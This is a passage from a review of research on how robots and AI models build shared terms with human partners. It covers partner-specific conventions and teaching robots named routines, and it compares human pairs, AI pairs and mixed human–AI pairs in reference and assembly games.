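The gains are largest in the manufacturing game, where followers often got stuck waiting for each other, though results there also varied a lot between the five training runs. In the matching game, the agent's testing lowered its score with fixed partners. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of no more than 5% in raw scores. The table shows a loss of nine percentage points because it counts each partner equally, including those whose only convention is worth little. With a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, the agent kept trying alternatives for three to six steps, while most of the other agents adopted it within one to three.

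All the partners in these tests were programs. With a human partner, each test would be an unexpected move, which in physical work might spoil material or cause a collision. The agent also steers towards whatever its designers score highly. A left-handed builder may have a good reason for an order of work that looks slower, and a robot that kept trying to change it would be annoying. The robot could instead ask people whether they would like to try another way.

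### From one partner to the whole community

Keeping a separate module for each partner leaves open what the agent should expect from a stranger. Shih and colleagues' task module averages over past partners, and Hawkins and colleagues develop a similar idea for the meanings of words. Their agents hold beliefs about each partner's lexicon and also about the community the partners belong to. When an agent learns something about one partner, it updates both:

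P(partner's lexicon, community's habits, given what happened) ∝ P(what happened, given the partner's lexicon) × P(partner's lexicon, given the community's habits) × P(community's habits)

The last two factors are what the agent expects before it knows a partner. As the agent gathers evidence about that partner, the first factor comes to outweigh them, so that person's unusual terms can override the default.

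Suppose a robot builds the TREE tower eight times each with Ana, Ben and Cara, in that order. The robot assumes that each person calls the tower either "cross" or "T", and starts by treating every possible split between the two names in the community as equally likely. Ana always says "cross". After eight trials the robot has no doubt about which name Ana uses, but she is only one person. In this simple case, its estimate of the chance that the next person says "cross" is (people who said it + 1) / (people met + 2), or 2/3.

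The table compares this with two simpler designs that Hawkins and colleagues also tested. An agent with no pooling carries nothing over from one partner to the next. An agent with complete pooling ignores who is speaking and counts all 24 trials together. The percentages are the probability each agent assigns to a stranger saying "cross" if all three partners say it.

| After working with | No pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
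|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ana | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Ana and Ben | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Ana, Ben and Cara | 50% | 80% | 96% |

If the robot uses a short name only when it is at least 70% sure, the partial-pooling version describes the blocks when it first meets Ana and Ben but starts with "cross" when it meets Cara. If Cara then says "T" all eight times, the chance of "cross" for the next stranger falls to 60%, so the robot describes the blocks to that person. It still says "T" to Cara and "cross" to Ana and Ben. The complete-pooling version would give "cross" a 65% chance even with Cara, who has never used the word.

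### Do people generalise this way?

In their 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds of a reference game. The speakers went back to long descriptions and shortened them again with the new partner, as we would expect if they thought their short names belonged to the first partner. Hawkins and colleagues extended this to 23 groups of four people. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three in turn, using the same four tangrams throughout. Partners swapped roles every four trials, and coloured avatars reminded them whom they were playing with.

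Descriptions got shorter over time with each partner and significantly longer when the partner changed. Still, each new partner's opening description was shorter than the previous partner's, by about 18% if the reported figure uses natural logarithms. Only the partial-pooling model predicted all three effects. The complete-pooling model predicted no increase in length when the partner changed, and the no-pooling model predicted opening descriptions of the same length for every partner.

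People could have written shorter openings because they were getting better at describing tangrams, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that their data on length can't rule this out. Their best evidence against it is that people in the same group who weren't currently playing together came to use more of the same words, while different groups settled on different ones. Practice alone wouldn't make the four people in a group agree on the same name.

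The groups were small and closed, though. By the time two people played together in the third round, each had already played with both of the others, so a name could pass between them before they spoke. An outsider would not have had that exposure. A robot shouldn't assume that a term from one workshop will work in the next, even if everyone in the first workshop uses it. Hawkins and colleagues note that designers could extend the model with another layer for communities within communities, such as electricians and carpenters on the same site.

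### When the task shapes the convention

The hardest problem for this view is that conventions often depend on the task in which they arose. Hawkins and colleagues showed this with pairs who played a game in which they communicated about eight objects using made-up words. In one version, the target object always appeared with something very similar, such as a light blue square next to a dark blue one. In another, the players never had to make such fine distinctions. The conventions came to reflect the distinctions each version required. In simulations of a smaller game, 79% of the words ended up referring to a single object when fine distinctions mattered, compared with 9% when they didn't.

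A pair that has only one C-shaped tower can call it "the C". If the next job has a large C and a small one, the name no longer identifies either one, although neither partner has changed, so the agent can't just attach its old partner module to the new task. In the lever experiment with people, pairs coordinated almost perfectly when the choice was the same as before and no better than chance when it wasn't, which suggests how an agent could decide what to keep. It could store each name with the alternatives present when the pair agreed on it, and add a detail when a new job includes something similar.

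A person's broad habits may carry over to more tasks than their specific terms do. Someone who names towers after letters, or points instead of describing positions, may do the same with shelves. An agent could learn these habits as a separate layer between the partner's individual terms and the community's. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing how experience carries over when the partner stays the same and the objects change, which would show whether such a layer is useful.

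### Groups, newcomers and supervisors

Much physical work involves more than two people. A speaker addressing several listeners has to choose words that all of them understand, and may find it hard to tell who has not understood. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction structure constrains the emergence of conventions in group communication*, studied how group size and opportunities for feedback affect conventions, and concluded that the structure of the interaction constrains whether conventions emerge. When a robot instructs a crew, one "okay" is weak evidence that everyone has understood. The robot should track which members have acted correctly on a term, and use the longer description until they all have.

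Working with several people in turn may also lead to better terms. *Instituting interaction* describes an experiment in which people told each other where they were in a maze. Some players always had the same partner, while others changed partners within a closed community. Most began with descriptions specific to one maze, and some moved on to a grid system, like the one in chess, that worked for mazes of any shape. The communities were more likely than the fixed pairs to arrive at the grid. If this holds for assembly, a robot that changes partners might pass on the terms that work most widely instead of keeping each pair's vocabulary private.

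Different pairs come to use different words, and outsiders can't always guess what those words mean. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark found in 1989 that people who overheard a conversation understood less than those who took part in it. Hawkins and colleagues note that the short descriptions at the end of a reference game often make no sense to overhearers who missed the beginning. Overhearers also can't ask a question or give a puzzled look to prompt the speaker to explain.

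Suppose Dana joins Ana and the robot halfway through a job and doesn't know the terms they use. If the robot keeps separate beliefs about each partner, it can keep saying "the cross" to Ana and describe the blocks to Dana. When it speaks to both, it can give the name and the description together, which teaches Dana the term without delaying the work for long. If it pooled all its beliefs about partners, it would treat Dana as if she had been there from the start.

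The newcomer may also be the robot. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models placed as overhearers did not improve over the rounds, so a robot may not learn a team's terms just by watching an experienced pair. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they do, a robot that joins a team should take part and ask what a term means instead of relying on what it has overheard.

A supervisor may need to check the work without learning the pair's terms. If Ana says "do the cross again, flipped" and the robot places a beam the wrong way round, the supervisor can't tell from the words whether Ana gave the wrong instruction or the robot misunderstood her. The robot could log the steps it understood each term to mean, along with the date the pair began using the term. Ana could then keep her instructions short, and the supervisor could compare the logged steps with what the robot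 built.

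## The view that people should teach the agent their terms

If a robot doesn't know what "pack the lunch" means, its partner can tell it which steps to do, so researchers who take this view see little need for an agent to guess. Jennifer Grannen, a Stanford roboticist, has worked on two robots of this kind. In *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, she points out that there are "humans in the home who know what the robot should be doing". She thinks designers should use what those people know.

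A definition gives the agent a chunk and its name together, so the agent doesn't have to discover chunks by looking for recurring steps, and nobody has to list what a name might mean. A definition also works for a nickname that no stranger could guess. The Instructors in Maeda and colleagues' LEGO study usually introduced tower names by defining them, without being asked.

### A language built from definitions

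*Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes Voxelurn, a program in which people type commands to build structures from small coloured cubes. At first it accepts only a core programming language with fewer than 100 rules. If someone types a phrase it can't interpret, it prompts them to define the phrase using commands it can already run, including any that people defined earlier.

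One user's definition of "add palm tree" unfolds like this, with each phrase defined by the lines indented beneath it:

```
add palm tree
    brown trunk height 3
        add brown top 3 times
            repeat 3 [add brown top]
    go to top of tree
        select very top of has color brown
    add leaves here
        select all sides
            select left or right or front or back
        add green
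```

The lines with nothing beneath them are core commands. They stack three brown cubes, select the highest brown cube, select the spaces around it and fill those with green. An agent would be unlikely to guess these steps from the words "palm tree". With ten colours, the small box that holds the tree could contain about 10^36 arrangements, so the program couldn't offer users a list to choose from either.

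Users define a phrase with one concrete example, and the program works out which parts can vary. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The colour, the direction and the number appear on both sides, so the program replaces them with blanks and can then interpret "add blue left times 5". But one user's definition of "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" failed to generalise because the values in the phrase didn't match those in the steps. If a phrase has several possible meanings, the program shows the results and learns from the user's choice, so it still does some inference.

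Forty-two people spent three days building whatever they liked with a shared vocabulary. They made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. Of the 36,589 commands whose results they accepted, 72.9% used language that someone had taught the program. The share was 85.9% among the last 10,000 commands and therefore about 68% among the earlier ones, so people took up the taught language quickly.

Much of that language had little to do with chunks, because the 85.9% also includes abbreviations that users taught the program, such as "l" for "select left". Better evidence for chunks is that the programs grew longer relative to the phrases that produced them, which suggests that people were packing more steps into each phrase. Wang and colleagues gave them extra reasons to do so, with prizes for good structures and bonuses for people whose definitions others used. They had also admitted only people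 who could copy a test structure exactly, which required some of the core language. *ANPL* (2023), a paper on programming in ordinary language, criticises Voxelurn for tying users to a language designed for one domain, a limit that *ANPL* does not impose.

### Teaching a robot during the work

*Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (2020) extended the idea towards robots and cited Voxelurn as the most closely related work. In *Vocal Sandbox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2024) built a robot arm that people could teach by talking to it, clicking on objects in a camera image or moving the arm by hand.

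The robot uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to turn each request into a sequence of named routines. Suppose a user asks it to pack the candy and it has no routine called "pack". It says that it doesn't know how to pack and asks for the steps, and the user answers, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." The system then stores a routine with four parts:

- the name, "pack";
- what it needs to be told, in this case an object;
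- a short description, "Retrieve the object and place it in the gift bag";
- the steps, which are to pick up the object, go to the gift bag and release.

The stored steps refer to "the object" instead of the candy, so the user can then say "pack the toy car". The language model finds the routine, puts the car in place of "the object" and breaks each step down until it reaches movements the arm can make. "Pick up", for example, becomes going to the car and closing the gripper.

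Teaching the agent a term can save words almost immediately. The steps above take ten words, and "pack the candy" takes three. If someone fills four bags with three objects each and spells out the steps every time, they need 120 words. Asking once with the short form, defining it, and then using it 11 more times takes 46. This calculation leaves out the time the user spends confirming plans. Teaching takes little extra effort here mainly because the user would have had to give the steps once anyway.

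In the main experiment, eight people without expertise filled four gift bags with each of three versions of the system. One version learned nothing, one learned only new phrases, and the full version also learned to recognise objects when users clicked on them. Grannen and colleagues report that people spent 22.1% less time supervising the full version than the comparison versions, and that its skills failed 67.1% less often. The clicking probably reduced failures more than the phrases did, because the full version failed significantly less often than the one that learned only phrases. It is less clear how much users preferred the full version, because the preprint gives it a 20.6% advantage for ease of use, while the version that Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues published in 2025 gives 31.2%.

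### Teaching before the work starts

Stopping to define terms interrupts the job, so *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to let people do most of their teaching beforehand. The user first types a goal, such as packing the children's lunches with Skittles while the user makes the sandwiches. They then try requests to see what plan the language model, now GPT-4 Turbo, would produce. If they don't like the plan, they can name a new routine, describe it and choose its steps from a menu. They can also edit or delete anything they have taught.

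The system includes the goal and the routines in the language model's instructions. Each time the robot finishes a plan, the system prompts the model to propose the next action towards the goal. The robot might ask, "Should I pack the Skittles next?" It displays the plan and waits for the user to agree.

To test the preparation separately, the researchers asked 26 people to watch a video of a robot bagging three items, then spend 20 minutes teaching the system so that it could do the same with few instructions. They counted how many of the planner's suggested actions matched those in the video.

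| What the planner received from the user | Matching actions, on average |
|---|---|
| Goal and routines | 8.96 |
| Goal only | 3.88 |
| Routines only | 2.76 |
| Neither | 0.44 |

The planner therefore needed information about both what the person wanted and what they called things. These people had all watched the same video, yet they taught routines under 33 different names. Five people used the most popular name, "pack", for three different sequences of steps. A better language model would probably need less help with the ordinary meaning of "pack", but it still couldn't determine which of the three sequences a given person meant.

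In the second study, nine people packed three lunch bags with ProVox and three with Vocal Sandbox, in random order, while also making the sandwiches. They took an average of 11.63 minutes with ProVox and 18.98 with Vocal Sandbox, hence the claim that ProVox is 38.7% faster. But the timing left out the 5.58 minutes people spent preparing ProVox. Including them brings its total to 17.21 minutes and reduces the advantage to about 9%. People could teach Vocal Sandbox during the timed period, so part of the 38.7% may be time spent on teaching that ProVox users had done beforehand. The preparation would be worth more over a longer job, or if a household could reuse its routines from one morning to the next.

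The paper's other headline figure is 31.9% less burden on the user, which Grannen and colleagues explain by saying that participants went along with the robot's plans 31.9% of the time. This is an indirect measure of burden. It could mean that the robot started about a third of the work, or that people turned down about two-thirds of its suggestions, which would itself have been a burden. The 19.0% drop in the time participants spent giving instructions is a more direct measure. Participants also rated ProVox significantly easier to use and more helpful, but with nine people the differences in trust and the other ratings were not significant.

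### What a general statement adds

People can also state rules that apply across many jobs. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026) studied this with simulated toy trucks in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*. Their agent begins without names for the parts or trucks. Some parts fit together but break a rule about what the truck should contain. For example, a dump truck must not have yellow parts.

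A demonstration leaves such a rule ambiguous. If the teacher swaps a yellow chassis centre for a red one, the swap doesn't show whether yellow is forbidden or red is required, or whether the rule covers every kind of truck. If the teacher states the rule, the agent translates it into logic that its planner can use immediately.

The researchers compared four agents that learned in different ways. The first had no shared names for parts and stored individual corrections. The second learned the names but stored no corrections. The third learned the names and stored corrections such as "use this instead of that". The fourth learned the names and also learned general rules from the teacher. Each agent attempted 30 series of 40 assemblies, with 22 types of part and six types of truck. The researchers added up five kinds of error, including using a forbidden part and having to ask where a part was.

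The agent without names made by far the most errors. The agent that stored corrections had no reliable advantage over the one with names alone, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The agent that learned general rules made consistently fewer errors than both. It was no better at recognising parts, so Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to planning.

Stored corrections did so little because each one covered only one wrong part and one right part, including their types and colours. Chassis centres come in three types and five colours, so when one yellow centre is wrong, the right one could be any of three types in any of the four other colours. The agent might need 12 corrections to learn to avoid that single part, whereas one sentence rules out every yellow part. An agent that generalised from its corrections would narrow the gap, and Park and colleagues suggest building one.

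The teacher in this study was a program that always stated the correct rule as soon as the agent broke it. Real people would sometimes forget, or state a rule too broadly. Some evidence suggests they would at least offer this kind of information. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), people who moved a robot through a task while talking also mentioned the order of the steps, the goal and mistakes to avoid, such as letting the gripper hit the table.

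### The effort of teaching

Many people find it hard to express their intentions in a form a robot can use. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 21 people 26 minutes of tutorial videos on Tabula, a tablet tool for programming a robot. The user speaks a command and draws a route on a map, and the software fills in the missing steps. Afterwards, 11 of them described a gap between understanding the rules and applying them. One said that users had to remember the vocabulary the robot would understand, whereas the purpose of teaching was to let the robot learn the person's vocabulary.

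Some of this difficulty comes from Tabula's design. Eleven people wanted to give instructions step by step, but Tabula didn't allow it. People define terms this way in Voxelurn and Vocal Sandbox. Long definitions still take work, though. In Voxelurn, they averaged 6.5 lines and ran to as many as 96.

A harder problem is that people can only teach what they know about themselves. The LEGO Instructor who used gestures for orientation but not for position might never think to mention this on a set-up screen. Grannen and colleagues acknowledge that ProVox ignores gestures and demonstrations, which can reveal preferences that people don't state. An agent could pick up habits like the Instructor's by watching, so even a designer who favours teaching has a reason to have the agent infer some things.

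### When a definition stops fitting

A definition that works in one scene can fail in another. The palm tree definition puts leaves around the highest brown cube, which is correct only if the tree is the tallest brown thing in the scene. If someone has already built a taller brown tower, the leaves could end up there. Wang and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem and let Voxelurn run a command as if the selected cubes were the only ones present. The system learned to rank that interpretation higher because users kept choosing it.

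The stored version of "pack" has a similar weakness. It leaves a blank for the object but not for the container, so the agent will keep using the gift bag after the pair have moved on to boxes. Four of the people who tried Tabula thought it was their job to prevent such failures by making sure the scene matched the program's assumptions. In a busy kitchen, that could take more effort than the short command saves.

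Supporters can reply that people can inspect a definition and correct it. In Vocal Sandbox, if a user says "pack the candy" and the robot reaches for a ball, the screen shows whether the language model chose the wrong object or the camera system mistook the ball for candy, so the user knows what to fix. The Tabula study supports this reply. Six people wanted to redo their program after looking at its steps, and one person could say exactly why it was wrong. But four wanted to edit a recording instead of starting again, so a display is more useful when people can change what they see.

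Inspection has limits in physical work because someone using both hands to make a sandwich may not read a screen, and they have to spot the mistake before the robot acts on it. Changing a definition can also affect other people who use it. In early versions of Voxelurn, users could redefine core commands, which caused confusion once "red" could mean several colours. Wang and colleagues then protected the core language. A workshop robot could similarly protect its basic commands and keep each person's definitions separate.

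### Who carries the work

A person who teaches the agent a term has to notice that some steps recur, name them, spell them out and revise them when the job changes. The agent stores the result and works out which parts can vary. If the agent infers the term instead, the person can get on with the job but has to answer the agent's questions and deal with its wrong guesses. Teaching therefore makes most sense when people will use a term often or when a wrong guess would spoil something.

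The person who teaches the agent may not be the one who benefits. Voxelurn's first users had to learn the core language so that later users could start with something easier, and the bonuses gave them a reason to write definitions that suited others. If Davies is right that speakers mostly try to save their own effort, workers may not bother to teach terms to a shared robot when those terms mainly help the next shift.

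People also differ in how much work they want to hand over. Among those who used Tabula, 11 liked how it filled in missing steps, 13 complained that this took away some of their control, and four said both. An agent could ask each partner which they prefer, or start by asking for definitions and take over more as the partner stops correcting it.

Grannen and colleagues say one shortcoming of Vocal Sandbox is that people always teach and the robot always follows. In ProVox, the robot can suggest actions, but people still have to come up with the terms. A robot could suggest terms too. If someone has asked it four times to pick up an item, move it over the bag and let go, the robot could offer to store the three steps under one name. The person would only have to agree or suggest a better name.

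## Why people and current models fail to settle on shared terms

Two people who keep describing the same items to each other get quicker and more accurate. When a general-purpose AI model replaces one of them, the pair usually makes more mistakes and agrees on fewer terms. There are three main explanations, and each calls for a different remedy, so a designer who acts on the wrong explanation could put a lot of work into an agent that still confuses its partner.

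Hua and Artzi suggested the brevity explanation, that models don't shorten their messages because writing takes them no effort. If this is the whole problem, models should be wordy with every partner, and a person and a model working together should do as well as two people once the model's messages are short.

The grounding explanation is that models don't make sure a partner has understood. They may ignore a question, repeat a mistake the partner already corrected, or replace a term that was working. If this explanation is right, two models together should do worst, since neither checks the other's understanding, and most problems should come after a misunderstanding.

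The perception explanation is that people and models divide up what they see differently, so a name for a figure that seems obvious to one partner means little to the other. If so, two people should do well together, as should two copies of one model, but a person paired with a model should struggle even when their messages are short and both try to clear up misunderstandings. This pair should have much less trouble with items that people and models already describe alike.

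### Shorter messages did not close the gap

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI models and mixed pairs in a game with ten tangrams. The model was GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. On each turn, the director typed a description of the target, the matcher chose a figure without discussing it, and both then saw the target and the choice. Partners swapped roles after every turn. Each pair played 50 turns, in five blocks that used every tangram once. The 109 people who finished the game did not know whether their partner was human.

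| | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy at the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description at the start | 20 | 58 | between the two |
| Words per description at the end | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Lexical overlap at the end | 0.43 | about twice the human figure | 0.30 |

After 50 turns together, the mixed pairs were still less accurate than two people who had just met. The AI pairs became almost perfectly accurate but hardly shortened their messages, as the brevity explanation predicts. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, so a wordy partner may lead the other to write more too.

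The AI pairs' high lexical overlap is weak evidence that they formed conventions. Jones and colleagues divided the number of words that two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across both. If a director says "leaping dancer with a big triangle arm" and later only "leaping dancer", the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29, even though the second description adds no new words. A model that repeats a long description word for word scores 1. People therefore score lower when they shorten their descriptions, which is a normal part of forming a convention.

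Two models may also use the same words without having agreed on them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* tested for this by comparing real GPT-5 pairs with artificial ones, made by matching descriptions of the same piece from models that had never interacted but were at a similar point in their games. About 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. Among people, about one turn in five did in real pairs, and very few did in artificial ones. The models' turns were roughly eight times as long as people's, which makes some overlap almost inevitable.

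Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that two models have formed a convention. The AI pairs' rise from 56% to 99% is better evidence that they learned something from playing together, because two copies that already agreed on everything would have scored well from the start.

Jones and colleagues then tested the brevity explanation. They wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They ran 39 games between a person and this version, 39 between a person and the original version, and 32 between two people. Pairs with the humanlike version wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and they were somewhat more accurate than pairs with the original version (p = .04). But they were still far less accurate than human pairs and had significantly lower lexical overlap.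 Since the messages were similar in length, the way of measuring overlap can't explain the lower overlap.

In this experiment, 59% of the people who played with the humanlike version thought their partner was human, compared with 84% of those who played with a real person and 12% of those who played with the original version. People recognising a machine and treating it differently therefore does not fully explain why the pairs failed.

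Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt were brief, consistent and highly accurate. The researchers had developed the prompt using games like these, adjusting it for length and style rather than accuracy. The short messages therefore show only that the adjustments worked, and the accuracy is more informative.

Jones and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to length can't be why mixed pairs fail. Their result shows that short messages aren't enough, but telling a model to write less isn't the same as giving it a reason to save effort. A person who wants to save effort shortens a description when the partner seems ready for it. The prompted model shortened its descriptions largely because the game had gone on longer, so it may have dropped words that its partner still needed.

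Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker model to balance brevity against success, and it worked well with people. But the model had also learned from human descriptions of tangrams, so this result doesn't show that other models lack only a pressure to be brief.

### What happens when the partners can talk

The matchers in the tangram game couldn't ask questions, which left little room for grounding. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* reports a game in which both partners could type as much as they liked. The director saw 12 baskets in a target order, and the matcher had to pick them out of 18 and put them in the same order. They kept their roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a different order each time. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly. The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and model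 as director and matcher.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Change per round, in percentage points | Words used | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 | fewest, and falling | above 50% |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | about three times the human figure at first, no clear fall | at least 60% |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | about twice the human figure, no clear fall | at the human level, then falling sharply |
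| Human and AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) | most, no clear fall | low |

The overlap figures here aren't comparable with those from the tangram game. They measure the share of content words in the new description that also appeared in the previous one, so a person who only dropped words would score 100%.

Only the human pairs became more accurate. Accuracy fell most when the model directed and a person matched. If the decline was steady, these pairs were placing only about 40% of the baskets correctly by the fourth round. They had started slightly ahead of the human pairs, so people could understand the model's descriptions well enough at first. The perception explanation doesn't predict such a good start.

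Later, the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had worked. In the first two rounds of one game, a person asked questions to tell a dark-handled basket from a very similar one, and placed it correctly both times. In the third round, the model described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described another wrong basket. The person replied that this basket was already in place, and the model answered "Got it" without giving the right description.

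When a person directed and the model matched, the director's descriptions were fairly short. These directors used only about 100 more content words per round than directors with human matchers, or roughly eight more per basket, and their descriptions got shorter. The pairs still had the lowest accuracy in the first round and didn't improve. This counts against the brevity explanation, since the partner doing most of the describing was already brief. Many of the remaining words in these pairs' conversations probably came from the model, which tended to repeat descriptions back and ask for unnecessary confirmation. One director picked up the model's phrase about a rabbit basket's feet and settled on "the front facing rabbit with feet", but the model mentioned the rabbit's red eyes again in its reply.

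Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, saw similar problems in a task closer to assembly. A Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to reproduce it from a set of 24. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more puzzles with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's progress.

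The pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the work. But the pairs did not get better over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept coming back, and the number of phrases that both partners used fell. Human Helpers who could see the work used fewer words as they went along, but as with the baskets, this didn't make the pairs more successful.

Earlier studies found that human pairs talk more when they lack a shared view, because they have to check whether they understand each other. Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 instead asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. In one exchange, a person asked "is that right?" and the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then gave the next instruction. In another, a person told the model to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle the model placed the same piece unrotated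 again. Poelitz and colleagues think people may ask fewer questions over time because the model does so little with them.

The study had no human pairs for comparison, so two people might not have improved over four puzzles either. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and the researchers stress that other models may behave differently.

These conversations are the best evidence for the grounding explanation, because they show models failing to answer questions and to remember corrections. The tangram game gives weaker evidence. Most directors kept more of a description's wording if the description had worked the last time. GPT-5 with its original prompt did this with another copy of itself, but not significantly with a person.

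With the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 did keep more of the wording that had worked, but its pairs still lagged behind human pairs. The grounding explanation also predicts that pairs of models should do worst, yet with tangrams they did best. The explanation could still hold if two models succeed in a different way. When the director repeats a long description almost word for word, the matcher can find the same text in its record and choose the figure that was right last time. A human director keeps changing and shortening the wording, so a model that relied on matching text would do worse with a person. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain how two models can become accurate with little of what psychologists would call grounding.

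### Why the two studies disagree about AI pairs

GPT-5 pairs rose to 99% with tangrams, while pairs of the newer GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% with baskets. Several differences between the games could explain the opposite trends.

The two games differed in what the models could learn from feedback. In the tangram game, the models saw the right answer after every turn, and their record kept the earlier pictures. In the basket game, feedback came only at the end of a round, and the record kept the earlier conversations but not the pictures. A model could read that a tall hamper had gone into slot 9, but it couldn't look back at the basket. Its instructions also said that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 returned every time. A model that took this literally had no reason to reuse a name.

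The tangram partners also swapped roles, so each copy of the model practised both describing and choosing. The tangram game marked one target at a time, while the basket director had to track its place in a sequence of 12. When the director described the baskets in the wrong order, a matcher who understood every word would still fill the wrong slot. Some of the fall in accuracy was therefore unrelated to whether the partners shared terms.

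The models' reasoning settings differed too, low in the tangram game and off in the basket game. In follow-up runs, the basket researchers tried GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning. These pairs placed 92%, 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round, compared with 77% with reasoning off. Because accuracy didn't rise steadily, the researchers saw no sign of common ground, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. The researchers ran each setting at most twice, and one basket changes a run's score by eight percentage points, so these runs can't show whether reasoning solves the problem.

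Pairs of AI models have also failed to form conventions with tangrams. *TRACE* describes a 2025 test by Zhao and Conwell on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while the AI pairs showed no comparable improvement. Using tangrams instead of baskets therefore can't fully explain why the GPT-5 pairs did well.

Members of both teams later worked together to find out why their results differed, and reported their findings in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket game, each with two copies of GPT-5.2 or two of GPT-5.5. This time they included pictures of the results from every earlier round in the record and told the models that the same baskets would return. Half the sessions used an implicit prompt, which asked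 the models to be "concise but informative". The other half used an explicit prompt based on the humanlike one, which demanded only one or two words in later rounds.

Accuracy was high with both prompts, but conversations were much shorter with the explicit one. With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710. The explicit prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 directors with the explicit prompt used fewer than three words per basket. All of those words came from the previous round, and the matchers got 97.5% of the baskets right.

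Zeng and colleagues conclude that the style of prompting caused the disagreement between the earlier studies. That explains why models in one condition learned to be brief and models in the others didn't, but not why accuracy fell so far in the original basket game, because this time it stayed high with both prompts. GPT-5.2 pairs with the explicit prompt lost some accuracy by the fifth round, perhaps because their messages had become too short, but they still got 92.5% of the baskets right. The fuller record and corrected instructions are more likely to explain the difference in accuracy between the original game and this one, but the researchers changed them together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

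The follow-up supports a limited form of the brevity explanation. The models used their shared history to say less when directly ordered to, but not when given a general request to be concise. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways that could have affected the result. The implicit prompt required the director to list a basket's distinguishing features before each message, which may have encouraged long descriptions.

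GPT-5.5, the latest model the team could test in June 2026, played only with copies of itself. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with human partners come from particular settings, and in the basket game from an unhelpful record, so they don't show the limit of what newer models can do with people.

### Whether people and models see the same things

The tangram results fit the perception explanation well in one respect. Pairs of people succeeded, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs did not, even with short messages. People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Another model classed 68% of the descriptions from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of those from AI pairs. The AI pairs mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with analogies.

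The humanlike prompt made analogies much more common, but the mixed pairs still lagged, perhaps because the model chose analogies that its partner didn't see. A model could call a figure a leaping dancer while the person sees someone falling downstairs. Jones and colleagues did not test this directly by measuring how well the model's analogies matched the ones people would have chosen.

The scores from the first block are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Two copies of GPT-5 presumably see tangrams the same way, yet they began at 56%, hardly better than the mixed pairs. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 wasn't good at recognising tangrams from anyone's description. Jones and colleagues suggest that the copies shared enough biases to build conventions later, even though their first descriptions often failed. That may be right, but the explanation then no longer predicts how well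 a pair will start, which makes it harder to test.

Some results do suggest a difference in perception between people and models. In a 2025 study cited by Zeng and colleagues, Alvin Tan and colleagues gave models conversations about tangrams. The models quickly got better at choosing the right figure when they had relevant context, but their errors had little in common with people's on the same trials.

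In the follow-up basket games, pairing GPT-5.2 with a different model also lowered accuracy. Mixed pairs of AI models ended between 8% and 63%, depending on which two played and who directed, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. This would be expected if different models see baskets differently. But the researchers again ran each combination at most twice, and some pairs started at only 25% or 33%. They had also chosen GPT-5.2 after trying several models, so the instructions may have suited it better.

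In the puzzle study, people and the model did come to share some terms. The program that moved the pieces gave each one an identification number, and GPT-4.1 mentioned these numbers in its messages. Human Helpers couldn't see the numbers, but many began to use them, with instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Both partners could use a number without agreeing on what the piece looked like. They shared the numbers more readily than descriptions, which fits the perception explanation. The study also shows that people will adapt to a model's terms, even when they have to memorise numbers, though the model adapted much less to theirs.

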